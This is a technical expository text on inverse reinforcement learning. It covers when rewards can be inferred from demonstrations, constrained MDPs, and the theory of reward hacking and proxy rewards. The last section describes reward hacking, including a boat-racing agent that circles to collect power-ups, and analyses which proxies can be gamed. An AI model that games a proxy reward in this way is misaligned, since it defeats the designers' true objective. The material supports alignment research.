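With potential 0 at A and 1 at B, the added reward is 0 for (A, stay), 0.5 for (A, move), −0.5 for (B, stay) and −1 for (B, move). Its return is 0 at P, 0.5 · 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0 at Q, and 2/3 · 0.5 − 1/3 · 1 = 0 at T. The deductions for staying in B or leaving it cancel the reward added for entering it.

In a fixed environment where every state is reachable, potential shaping accounts for every addition to the reward that changes all policies' returns by the same amount. The polytope of occupancy measures has |S| fewer dimensions than a reward has entries, so there are |S| independent additions of this kind, and potential shaping provides exactly |S|. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case where every state has the same potential. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically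 if and only if they differ by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. If rewards may depend on the next state, one can also change them in any way that preserves the expected reward of each state-action pair.

The shaping directions are perpendicular to the polytope, so projecting a reward onto the directions parallel to the polytope removes any shaping. For the reward of 1 for staying in B, the projection is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), in the order used for the occupancies. Its returns at P, Q and T are −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, each 0.2 below the original. All rewards that differ only by shaping have the same projection, so it is a convenient representative. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar least-squares representative, weighted by how often the expert visits each pair, so that there is a single reward to estimate.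 The choice is a convention, and the expert's actual reward may be any other member of the family.

### What a noisy expert adds

An expert who sometimes takes worse actions is more informative than a perfect one, provided that the learner knows how the mistakes arise. The usual model is an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the expected reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of its action choices. Such an expert takes every action with some probability, and it takes actions with a higher long-run value more often. Cao and colleagues prove that a policy π is optimal for this expert exactly when the reward has the form

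R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for some function v. Compared with the formula for the cone, the unknown penalties c(s, a) have given way to λ log π(a | s), which the learner can compute from the behaviour. The remaining terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. The expert's policy consists of |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, so |S| of the |S||A| rewards must stay open.

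Identifying a reward up to shaping is enough to rank all policies. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for Boltzmann-rational experts, whose action probabilities depend on how much return each action would give up if all later choices were optimal. Economists reach the same formula with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people always take the best action, but shocks that only they observe affect what each action is worth to them. Kang shows that, with suitably scaled shocks, this model and the entropy-regularised one produce identical behaviour.

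Suppose that an expert with λ = 1 moves out of A with probability 3/4 and stays in B with probability 3/4. The better action in each state is then three times as likely as the other, and log 3 is about 1.1. Three of the rewards that explain this behaviour are:

| Reward | A stay | A move | B stay | B move | Return of P | Return of Q | Return of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
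| Place | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Crossing | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.73 |

Under "Actions", the expert values two particular actions. Under "Place", it values being in B. Under "Crossing", it is rewarded for entering B and loses the same amount on leaving. The returns differ at most by a constant, so all three rank the policies in the same order, with the same differences in return.

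Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of rewards. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state, "Place" is the only candidate, up to a constant. Kang also discusses an approach by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), who assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state. Setting the reward for staying to 0 in both states yields "Crossing". If staying in B is worth 1.1, as under "Actions", this assumption gives the wrong reward, and nothing in the data shows the error.

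Tasks that end after a fixed number of steps can be an exception. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers entropy-regularised experts in deterministic environments where every state-action pair can lead to every other. If the task is long enough and the reward doesn't change over time, behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of all cycles have no common divisor above 1. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough, so the two-state example qualifies. The exception exists because, when the task ends at a fixed time, no later step cancels the potential of the last state. The paper recommends that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values use a maze in which it can stay put.

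Random transitions can leave much more about the reward undetermined. In another of the paper's examples, every action leads to a uniformly random state. The policy then has no influence on which states the agent visits, so a reward that depends only on the state cannot be inferred from behaviour.

### Several imperfect experts

Demonstrations often come from several people, none of whom is optimal. Instead of modelling their mistakes, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the whole set of compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set. For each demonstrator k with occupancy measure d_k, they need an upper limit ε_k on how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. A reward stays in the set if it satisfies

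max_d Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) − Σ d_k(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ ε_k for every k

where the maximum runs over the polytope. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which gives the limits a fixed scale. With one demonstrator and a limit of 0, the set is the part of the normal cone that meets this requirement. Each further demonstrator can only shrink it.

Suppose one demonstrator follows Q and is optimal, while another follows T and loses at most 0.1. A reward of 1 for staying in B explains the first demonstrator, but T would lose 0.5 under this reward, so the second demonstrator rules it out. The paper proves that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if the limit on its loss is below α/m, where α is its occupancy on pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and m is the number of pairs already visited. Here the threshold is (1/3)/2 = 1/6, which is stricter than necessary, since any limit below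 1/2 would have shrunk the set.

The set can approach the right one even if no demonstrator is optimal. If some mixture of the demonstrators is at L1 distance δ from the optimal occupancy measure, and the corresponding average of their limits is ε, the optimal policy loses at most δ + ε under any reward that remains. A second guarantee holds even without a mixture close to the optimal occupancy measure, provided that, for each reward under which the optimal policy loses a lot, some demonstrator is close enough to its limit to rule that reward out. The paper also constructs cases where the first guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while two standard methods keep a constant error. One method fits a noise level to each demonstrator, and the other ranks the demonstrators.

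All this depends on the limits, which must come from outside the data. Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, while very loose ones exclude almost nothing. A constant reward always stays in the set because every policy is optimal under it, so the method needs another rule for choosing a useful reward from the set.

More data from the same expert reduce a different kind of error. For entropy-regularised experts and tasks of fixed length, the 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for the imitation error also holds for the squared error in the reward weights. They also show that no method can do substantially better when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Their error measure weights each direction of change in the reward weights by how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. Directions that leave behaviour unchanged get zero weight, so the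 1/n rate doesn't apply to them.

### Taking the reward elsewhere

A shaping term does not affect the ranking of policies in the environment where the learner inferred the reward, but it can if the dynamics change. Suppose a fault in the two-state environment makes "move" in B leave the agent in B. The policy that always moves now has the occupancy measure (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The shaping term (0, 0.5, −0.5, −1) gives it a return of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while P and Q still get 0, so the term now changes how the policies compare.

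The size of the potential is arbitrary, so the damage can be large. Suppose the true reward is 1 for staying in B, and the learner subtracts four times the addition from it, so that the inferred reward is (0, −2, 3, 4). In the old environment, both rewards give P, Q and T returns of 0, 0.5 and 0. In the new environment, the inferred reward gives a return of 1 for always moving and 0.5 for Q. An agent that maximises the inferred reward therefore always moves and earns a true return of 0, although 0.5 was available.

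Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. With γ = 0.9 and the original dynamics, the addition (0, 0.5, −0.5, −1) has a return of 0 at P, −0.4 for moving to B and staying there, and −0.21 for always moving.

This is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, because they let rewards depend on the next state. Their added term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), changes when the same action leads to a different state. In the faulty environment, moving in B would then add −0.5 instead of −1, and always moving would again get 0. But the learner never saw this transition before the fault, so the expert's behaviour does not constrain that transition's reward at all.

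Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general result. Wherever the transition probabilities of the two environments differ, one can choose any expected values for the new environment and find a reward that has them and is compatible with the old behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a difference in a single state, however small, is enough for two compatible rewards to have different optimal policies after the change. They prove the same for any change of discount factor, as long as actions have some influence on the next state. These are worst-case results. A learner with a well-founded assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state, may transfer its reward successfully, but the guarantee then comes from the assumption rather than the demonstrations.

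### When several environments settle the question

If the expert also acts in the changed environment, the ambiguity may disappear. After the fault, both actions in B lead to B, so only their immediate rewards can affect the expert's choice between them. The expert from the table would stay with probability 0.75 under "Actions", 0.5 under "Place" and 0.9 under "Crossing".

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for identifying a reward shared by two entropy-regularised experts with different dynamics or discount factors. The experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if no non-constant potentials in the two environments produce the same addition to the reward. This matters because, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, such a shared addition would not affect either expert's behaviour.

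With potentials x at A and y at B, the addition is −x/2 for (A, stay), y/2 − x for (A, move) and −y/2 for (B, stay), both before and after the fault. The potentials must therefore be the same in both environments. For (B, move), the addition is x/2 − y before the fault and −y/2 after it, and these are equal only if x = y. The addition is then −x/2 for every state and action, so the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant.

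*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the condition into a rank test on a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown state value in each environment. Its rank must be 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of columns, because the reward can be identified only up to a constant. If only the discount factors differ, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert.

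A reward estimated from limited data can be inaccurate even when the environments pass the rank test. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the observed policies can become large errors in the reward if the equations are close to losing rank. Two almost identical environments may therefore pass the test and still be of little use. Changing only the starting state doesn't help if the expert is entropy-regularised and its policy is already known in every state, because the shaping terms stay the same.

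### Wrong assumptions about the expert

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate study what happens if this assumption is wrong. In their setting, the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and chooses any reward that would produce it under the assumed model. They call the model robust if, whatever the true reward is, every reward the learner could choose gives the same ranking of policies as the true reward or, as a weaker requirement, the same optimal policies.

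| Assumed model | Ranking is right if and only if | Optimal policies are right if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The expert is Boltzmann-rational, at any noise level | The expert takes every action with some probability and the optimal actions most often |
| Entropy-regularised | The expert is entropy-regularised, with any λ | No simple condition |
| Optimal | Never, if the assumption is wrong | Never, if the assumption is wrong |

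Getting the noise level wrong is harmless. If the learner assumes λ = 1 and the truth is 2, it recovers half the reward, and the ranking stays the same. Confusing the two kinds of noise is more serious. Suppose an expert moves out of A with probability 3/4 and stays in B with probability 0.51. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that staying in B is slightly better than leaving, so Q is the best policy. A learner that assumes entropy regularisation with λ = 1 concludes that T is better than Q by about 0.05. Under this model, the expert also values randomness itself, and its choices are more random in B, so the same behaviour implies a lower reward for being there. Under the reward this learner infers, the expert's most frequent action in B is not optimal, which violates the condition for the Boltzmann model in the table.

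Errors about the environment or the discount factor are at least as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a wrong discount factor, inference fails for every model whose predictions potential shaping does not change, again provided that actions influence the next state. With wrong transition probabilities, it fails for every model that depends only on expected rewards. All the models in the table belong to both groups.

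For example, an expert may value staying in A at 0.6 and staying in B at 1, and stay in A only because γ is 0.5. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and gives moving a reward of 0 mistakes this impatience for a preference, and concludes that staying in A must be worth at least 0.9 times as much as staying in B. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 and this inferred reward can then stay in A for a true return of 0.6, although moving to B would give 0.9. Inferring rewards from human behaviour is hard because most IRL methods assume a constant discount factor, while behavioural research suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically.

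These conditions require exactly the right ranking or the right optimal policies, so an inferred reward that fails them may still be useful. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model from data and met considerable practical difficulties. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved that learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour always admits degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, an expert who always stays in A might be maximising a reward for being there, or might hate being there and be choosing the worst available policy.

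## Safety constraints as limits on occupancy

Inference rarely determines a reward completely, and a designer who doesn't want safety to depend on the inferred reward can set a separate limit. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to spend at most a tenth of its time in a busy corridor, however much reward its deliveries earn. The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of Altman's 1999 book. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions to an MDP and caps the expected discounted total of each.

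### Cutting the polytope

An expected cost has the same form as a return, so the problem is to

maximise Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), subject to Σ d(s, a) Cᵢ(s, a) ≤ bᵢ for every i

together with the flow constraints. Cᵢ(s, a) is the i-th cost and bᵢ is its cap. If the cost is 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the left side of the cap is the discounted share of time spent there. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a wireless network whose controller maximises the bitrate within an energy budget.

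Each cap is a linear inequality that cuts a piece off the polytope, so the problem remains a linear program with one more row. In the two-state example, suppose that staying in B gives a reward of 1 and that the agent may spend at most 0.25 of its discounted time in B. That fraction is 1/2 at Q and 1/3 at T, so the cap removes both corners. It leaves a smaller triangle whose corners are P, the midpoint of the edge from P to Q, and the point three quarters of the way from P to T. The return is highest at the midpoint, M = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), where it is 0.25.

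Dividing by the state occupancies gives a policy that stays in A with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and never leaves B. The policy has to randomize because the only deterministic stationary policies that satisfy the cap never leave A and earn nothing. A single cap creates new corners only where it crosses an edge of the polytope, and a point on an edge is a mixture of two deterministic policies.

The same holds far beyond finite examples, with one exception. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that some randomised stationary policy is optimal under continuity conditions, and they note that deterministic policies are not enough in general. The exception is when neither the starting distribution nor the transitions give any single state positive probability. Deterministic policies are then enough, because the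 agent can base its choices on the fine details of a state that is itself random.

### Multipliers as prices

One can replace the cap with a penalty for cost. The reward becomes R(s, a) − λ C(s, a), where λ ≥ 0 is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. In the example, staying in B now gives a reward of 1 − λ and moving in B gives −λ. The returns are 0 for P, (1 − λ)/2 for Q and −λ/3 for T, so Q is best when λ is below 1 and P is best when it is above 1.

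To compare this with the constrained problem, we add back λb, the penalty on the permitted amount. The total is then 1/2 − λ/4 for λ up to 1 and λ/4 for larger λ. It is never below the constrained optimum of 0.25, and it equals that optimum at λ = 1. This equality is strong duality, which holds for any finite CMDP in which some policy meets the caps. The multiplier at this point also measures how fast the best return rises as the cap is raised. Raising the cap by 0.01 raises the best return by 0.01, until the cap reaches 0.5 and no longer limits the return.

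But the right value of λ does not identify the right policy. At λ = 1, both P and Q have a return of 0, so every mixture of them is optimal, including Q, which breaks the cap. No other Markovian reward singles out M either, because M is the midpoint of the edge between P and Q. Its return is always the average of theirs, so it can be optimal only if they are too.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show when the two problems coincide. The constrained optimum is always among the best policies for the priced reward. If the objective also includes a strictly convex penalty, such as the negative entropy of the agent's choices, the best policy is unique, so the priced reward is enough to find it. But the penalty changes the objective, so this policy is generally not exactly M.

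A designer may also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, formalise this with an objective called ConSat. Among policies that meet a threshold on one return, ConSat prefers those with a higher value of a second return. Policies that miss the threshold rank below all of these, ordered by how close they come to it. In the example, M ranks above P because it earns more, and above Q because Q breaks the cap. A Markovian reward cannot produce this order, since it gives M a return halfway between those of P and Q.

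Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true of every ConSat problem except in degenerate cases, where no policy gets above the threshold, every policy meets it, or both returns rank all policies identically. The proof also covers other non-linear ways of combining several returns. The result is about complete rankings of policies, so if the constrained optimum happens to be deterministic, as in the example with a cap of 0, some Markovian reward still makes it optimal.

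### Why training oscillates

The right penalty per unit of cost depends on the environment, so training usually has to find it. The agent improves its policy for the current penalty, which then rises if the cost is above the cap and falls if it is below. Suppose the penalty in the example starts at 0.95 and each update adds 0.4 times the excess cost. The best policy is Q, which exceeds the cap by 0.25, so the penalty rises to 1.05. The best policy is then P, which is 0.25 below the cap, so the penalty returns to 0.95. Training alternates between Q and P and never reaches M, although the average of their occupancy measures is exactly M.

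*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with three locations. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored locations and as much of the rest as possible in the third. The right multipliers are both 1, which makes every policy optimal. In the paper's simulations, the multipliers kept rising and falling and the policy kept switching, so stopping training at any point would not have given a good policy.

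Practical systems learn gradually, which adds delays. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy breaks the constraint if the multiplier λ reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if it reacts too fast. The multiplier is unstable even when the policy is fixed, because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. The minimising λ is therefore either 0 or the highest value allowed, unless the cost is exactly at the cap. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an entropy bonus for the policy doesn't remove this all-or-nothing response.

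Averaging is one remedy, but the usual guarantees apply to a mixture policy, which draws one of the policies from training at random and runs it. Lu and colleagues point out that the policy drawn may break the constraint badly, so practitioners tend to deploy the final policy, for which the guarantees don't hold. Their alternative, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. With a penalty parameter of 10 in the example, the best policy spends 0.35 of its time in B when the multiplier is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1, where M is now the only optimum. The objective is no longer linear in occupancy, so the reward used for each update has to change with the current policy.

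For problems small enough to list every state, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the optimal return and of the caps after on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On a small cliff-walking task, their method converged smoothly where a standard primal-dual method oscillated. On larger control tasks, it performed about as well as heavily engineered baselines such as PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used primal-dual method.

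Ties matter less when the agent faces many different situations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests different values of the penalty weight λ on language models from the Llama and Qwen families, using prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. Values below the calibrated λ broke the cap on average harmfulness, while higher values met it but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibrated λ met the cap without this loss. A plausible reason is that a small change in λ changes the chosen answer for only a few prompts, so average harmfulness changes gradually instead of jumping as it does between P and Q.

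### What an expected cap hides

An occupancy measure is an average over runs. The policy that stays in A with probability 2/3 moves to B with probability 1 and then never leaves. An agent that tosses a coin at the start and follows either P or Q for the whole run has the same occupancy measure, M, but half its runs never enter B. A third agent stays in A on its first step, moves to B on its second and remains there. Its first step has weight 1/2, its second 1/4 and the rest together 1/4, so its occupancy measure is also M.

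| Policy | Runs that enter B | Runs with more than 0.25 of their time in B | Average share of time in B, worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A with probability 2/3 | All | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| Toss a coin once, then follow P or Q | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Stay once, then move to B | All | None | 0.25 |

All three policies have the same return and expected cost, and no set of caps on expected costs can distinguish them. Which one is safest depends on the kind of harm. If entering B once does irreversible damage, the coin toss is best, because half the runs never enter B. If harm builds up with the time spent in B, the third policy is best, because no run exceeds the limit.

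Discounting also gives later visits to B much less weight than early ones, so an agent can meet a cap of 0.25 and still spend most of its time there. Two of these policies end up in B permanently in every run. With γ = 0.99, an agent could enter B for good after 138 steps and still meet the cap.

Most limits on expected occupancy constrain only an average over runs, but a limit of zero bans a state-action pair completely, because any policy that satisfies it visits the pair with probability zero. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a requirement of this kind, in which the constraint must hold with probability 1 at every step. The requirement is still linear in occupancy, but if transitions are random, there may be no policy that meets it.

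### Limits on individual runs

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run. Requiring at most 10% of runs to spend more than 0.25 of their time in B rules out the first two policies in the table and permits the third. But it doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% can be. A tail-risk constraint caps the average cost of the worst runs, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Capping this average at 0.3 for the worst half of runs would also permit only the third policy. Yinlam Chow and colleagues developed methods for CVaR in reinforcement learning in 2015.

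Both constraints depend on the distribution of costs over whole runs, which the occupancy measure doesn't contain. State augmentation supplies this information by adding part of the history to the state. If the state includes the discounted time already spent in B, the agent can stop before a run exceeds its allowance. The augmented MDP has its own occupancy polytope, in which the three policies are different points. But its state space is larger, and the designer has to know in advance which part of the history matters.

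Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the current multipliers to the state instead. They train one policy that can respond to any combination of multipliers, and continue to update the multipliers while the agent acts. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement. They tested this on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements. The guarantee covers long-run averages in each run, so the agent may still fall behind for a while. It therefore offers little protection if one violation could cause a disaster.

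Another approach limits the expected future cost from each state and gives each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to represent these multipliers. The network can generalise wrongly and penalise safe states near a hazard, which makes the oscillation worse, so the paper adds an augmented Lagrangian to stabilise training.

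### Learning from an expert who obeys a limit

Constraints also change what a learner can infer from demonstrations. Suppose an expert's occupancy measure is M, moving is worth nothing and staying in A is worth 0.2. A learner that doesn't know about the cap can explain M only if P and Q earn the same, so it concludes that staying in B is worth exactly 0.4. A learner that knows about the cap can conclude only that staying in B is worth at least 0.4, since the expert might stay there longer without the cap. If staying in B is actually worth 1 and the cap is lifted, Q earns 0.5 and P earns only 0.2, but the first learner would be indifferent between them.

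Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general version for an entropy-regularised expert, whose behaviour normally determines the reward up to potential shaping. Each cap that the expert only just meets adds another direction of ambiguity, because adding any positive multiple of the capped cost to the reward does not change the expert's behaviour. They also prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under every threshold and under small changes to the dynamics if and only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. This is possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known features that no combination of shaping and costs can reproduce.

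The experiment used a gridworld of 36 cells, where the expert was capped at 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles. The learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure and fitted a reward either for only the 20 boundary cells, which satisfies the condition on features, or for all 36 cells, which does not. The table shows how much entropy-regularised return each learned reward lost under the original caps and after they were removed.

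| Learner | Cells with a reward | Loss with caps | Loss without caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the caps | 20 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | Below 10⁻¹² |
| Knows the caps | 36 | Below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the caps | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the caps | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

With all 36 cells, the learner that ignored the caps imitated the expert fairly well by assigning low reward to the forbidden rectangles. The reward it learned did worst of all once the caps were removed. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because the learner was given the exact occupancy measure.

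The opposite problem is to infer the constraint when the reward is known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint until the policy reproduces an expert's demonstrations. If an action would have yielded more reward but the expert never took it, the learner infers that the constraint forbids it.

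Putting the constraint into the reward as a correction would be simpler. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) compares the two approaches and finds that the bound on the number of samples is smaller for the correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. But the correction may not keep the agent safe in other environments. Suppose staying in B gives a reward of 1 and the expert never goes there because B is forbidden. Subtracting 1.2 for staying in B explains this behavior. If staying in B gives a reward of 3 in a new environment, the corrected reward is 1.8 and the agent goes to B, whereas an explicit ban would keep it out.

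An explicit constraint may not transfer either. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, in an idealised setting, constraint inference recovers every state from which failure is inevitable. Their example is a driver in a forest, who avoids both the trees and any combination of position and speed that makes a crash inevitable. Safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two. The set of states that constraint inference recovers depends on the vehicle, so it would be too large for a car with better brakes and too small for one with worse brakes, which could then crash while obeying the learned constraint.

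Zhang and colleagues avoid collecting unsafe data by learning a local model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations. They use it to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's, and treat this behaviour as forbidden. In simulated robot control, their method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from stored data. It assumes the expert is locally optimal, so if the expert overlooked a better route, the method would tend to classify that route as unsafe.

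### Does a constraint only move the problem?

One objection is that someone still has to specify the costs and thresholds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes writing constraints that reflect every safety requirement as too expensive and impractical, even with dedicated engineering. In an experiment with a small language model, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises helpfulness subject to a cap on harmfulness. Separate learned models score helpfulness and harmfulness, so the constraint relies on a proxy just as the objective does, and the user still has to choose the cap.

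Learning the constraint doesn't fully answer the objection, because people's preferences may mix the task with safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual methods need someone to separate the two first, either by supplying the task reward or by collecting different labels for each.

Still, a cap protects against some errors that a fixed penalty does not. Suppose the designer enters a reward of 10 instead of 1 for staying in B. Under the cap, M remains the best policy, and the multiplier rises from 1 to 10. With a fixed penalty of 1.2 for being in B, the agent would stay in A under the correct reward, but under the mistaken one it goes to B at once and spends half its discounted time there. To set a cap, the designer needs to know how much time in B is acceptable, but not how much reward would justify it. In many applications, such as those with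 an energy budget or a legal limit, the acceptable time is much easier to determine.

Errors in the threshold also tend to be easier to see. If the designer sets the cap at 0.3 instead of 0.25, the agent spends at most 0.05 more of its time in B, and the multiplier shows how much return the difference is worth. Errors in the cost function are as dangerous as errors in the reward. Suppose the designer assigns a cost only to staying in B, and the reward is 1 for moving in B. The best policy is then T, which spends a third of its time in B at a measured cost of 0, so lowering the cap, even to 0, would not change the best policy.

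## How optimising a proxy first helps and then harms

If a designer cares about all the time an agent spends in B but penalises only staying there, the penalty is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true objective. Optimising a proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines which proxies make reward hacking impossible.

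A pair of rewards is hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable. So is a trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same return. It is less obvious whether there are any others.

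### Why two different rewards must disagree

For an agent that can follow any stochastic policy, there are no others, because returns are linear in occupancy. Projecting a reward onto the directions parallel to the polytope, which removes any potential shaping, gives the direction in which its return rises fastest. Let u₀ be this direction for the true reward and u₁ for the proxy, both scaled to length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction u₀ − u₁, starting inside the polytope, changes the true return in proportion to

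u₀ · (u₀ − u₁) = 1 − cos θ

and the proxy return in proportion to cos θ − 1. Unless θ is 0, the true return rises and the proxy return falls, so the rewards rank the policies at the two ends of the step in opposite orders. If θ is 0, the rewards rank all policies identically.

The argument works for any set of policies that contains a small region extending in every direction around one point. Skalse and colleagues therefore get the same result for an agent limited to near-optimal policies or to almost deterministic ones, since both sets contain such a region.

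Finite sets of policies are different. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot makes a definite choice for each room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too. Cleaning the attic with probability 1/2, and no other room, has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the kitchen (1/2 rather than 0) but is worth less (1/2 rather than 1).

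Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every comparison between policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies that the true reward ranks differently become tied. The reward at that point is not equivalent to the true reward, but it is unhackable because no comparison has reversed.

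Suppose the true reward in the two-state example is 2 for staying in B and 0.6 for moving in B, so that P, Q and T have returns of 0, 1 and 0.2. A proxy reward of 1 for staying in B gives them returns of 0, 0.5 and 0. This proxy doesn't distinguish P from T, but it is unhackable among these three policies. It is hackable among all policies, however, because the mixture 0.9 P + 0.1 Q has a higher proxy return than T (0.05 against 0) but a lower true return (0.1 against 0.2).

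*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the occupancy measures in the finite set not all lie on one line. If the agent can choose only between Q and T, every reward ranks them correctly, reverses them or makes them tie, so no interesting proxy exists.

The result for stochastic policies implies that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is hackable when seen as a proxy for everything people value. But Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as one that solves climate change, which an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, under which a correlated proxy is hackable only if optimising it leads to a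 lower true return than that of a trusted policy. Hackability also does not measure how likely training is to reach a reversal, or how much true return would be lost.

### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues address both questions in their work on Goodhart's law, usually stated as the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. For a proxy reward, the law predicts that optimisation first raises the true return and then lowers it.

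The projected angle, θ in the argument above, measures how wrong a proxy is. The plain distance between two lists of rewards would be a poor measure, because multiplying a reward by 10 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the family of measures that includes the projected angle. A STARC metric replaces each reward with a standard representative, such as its projection, scales the representatives to the same length and measures the distance between them. The paper proves that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores how the environment works, guarantees neither bound.

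Regret here means the true return that an agent could lose by switching from any policy to one with at least the same proxy return, relative to the range of possible true returns. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that the upper bound ensures that regret is small when two rewards are close, and the lower bound ensures that rewards are far apart only when regret can be large. Skalse and Abate show that any measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

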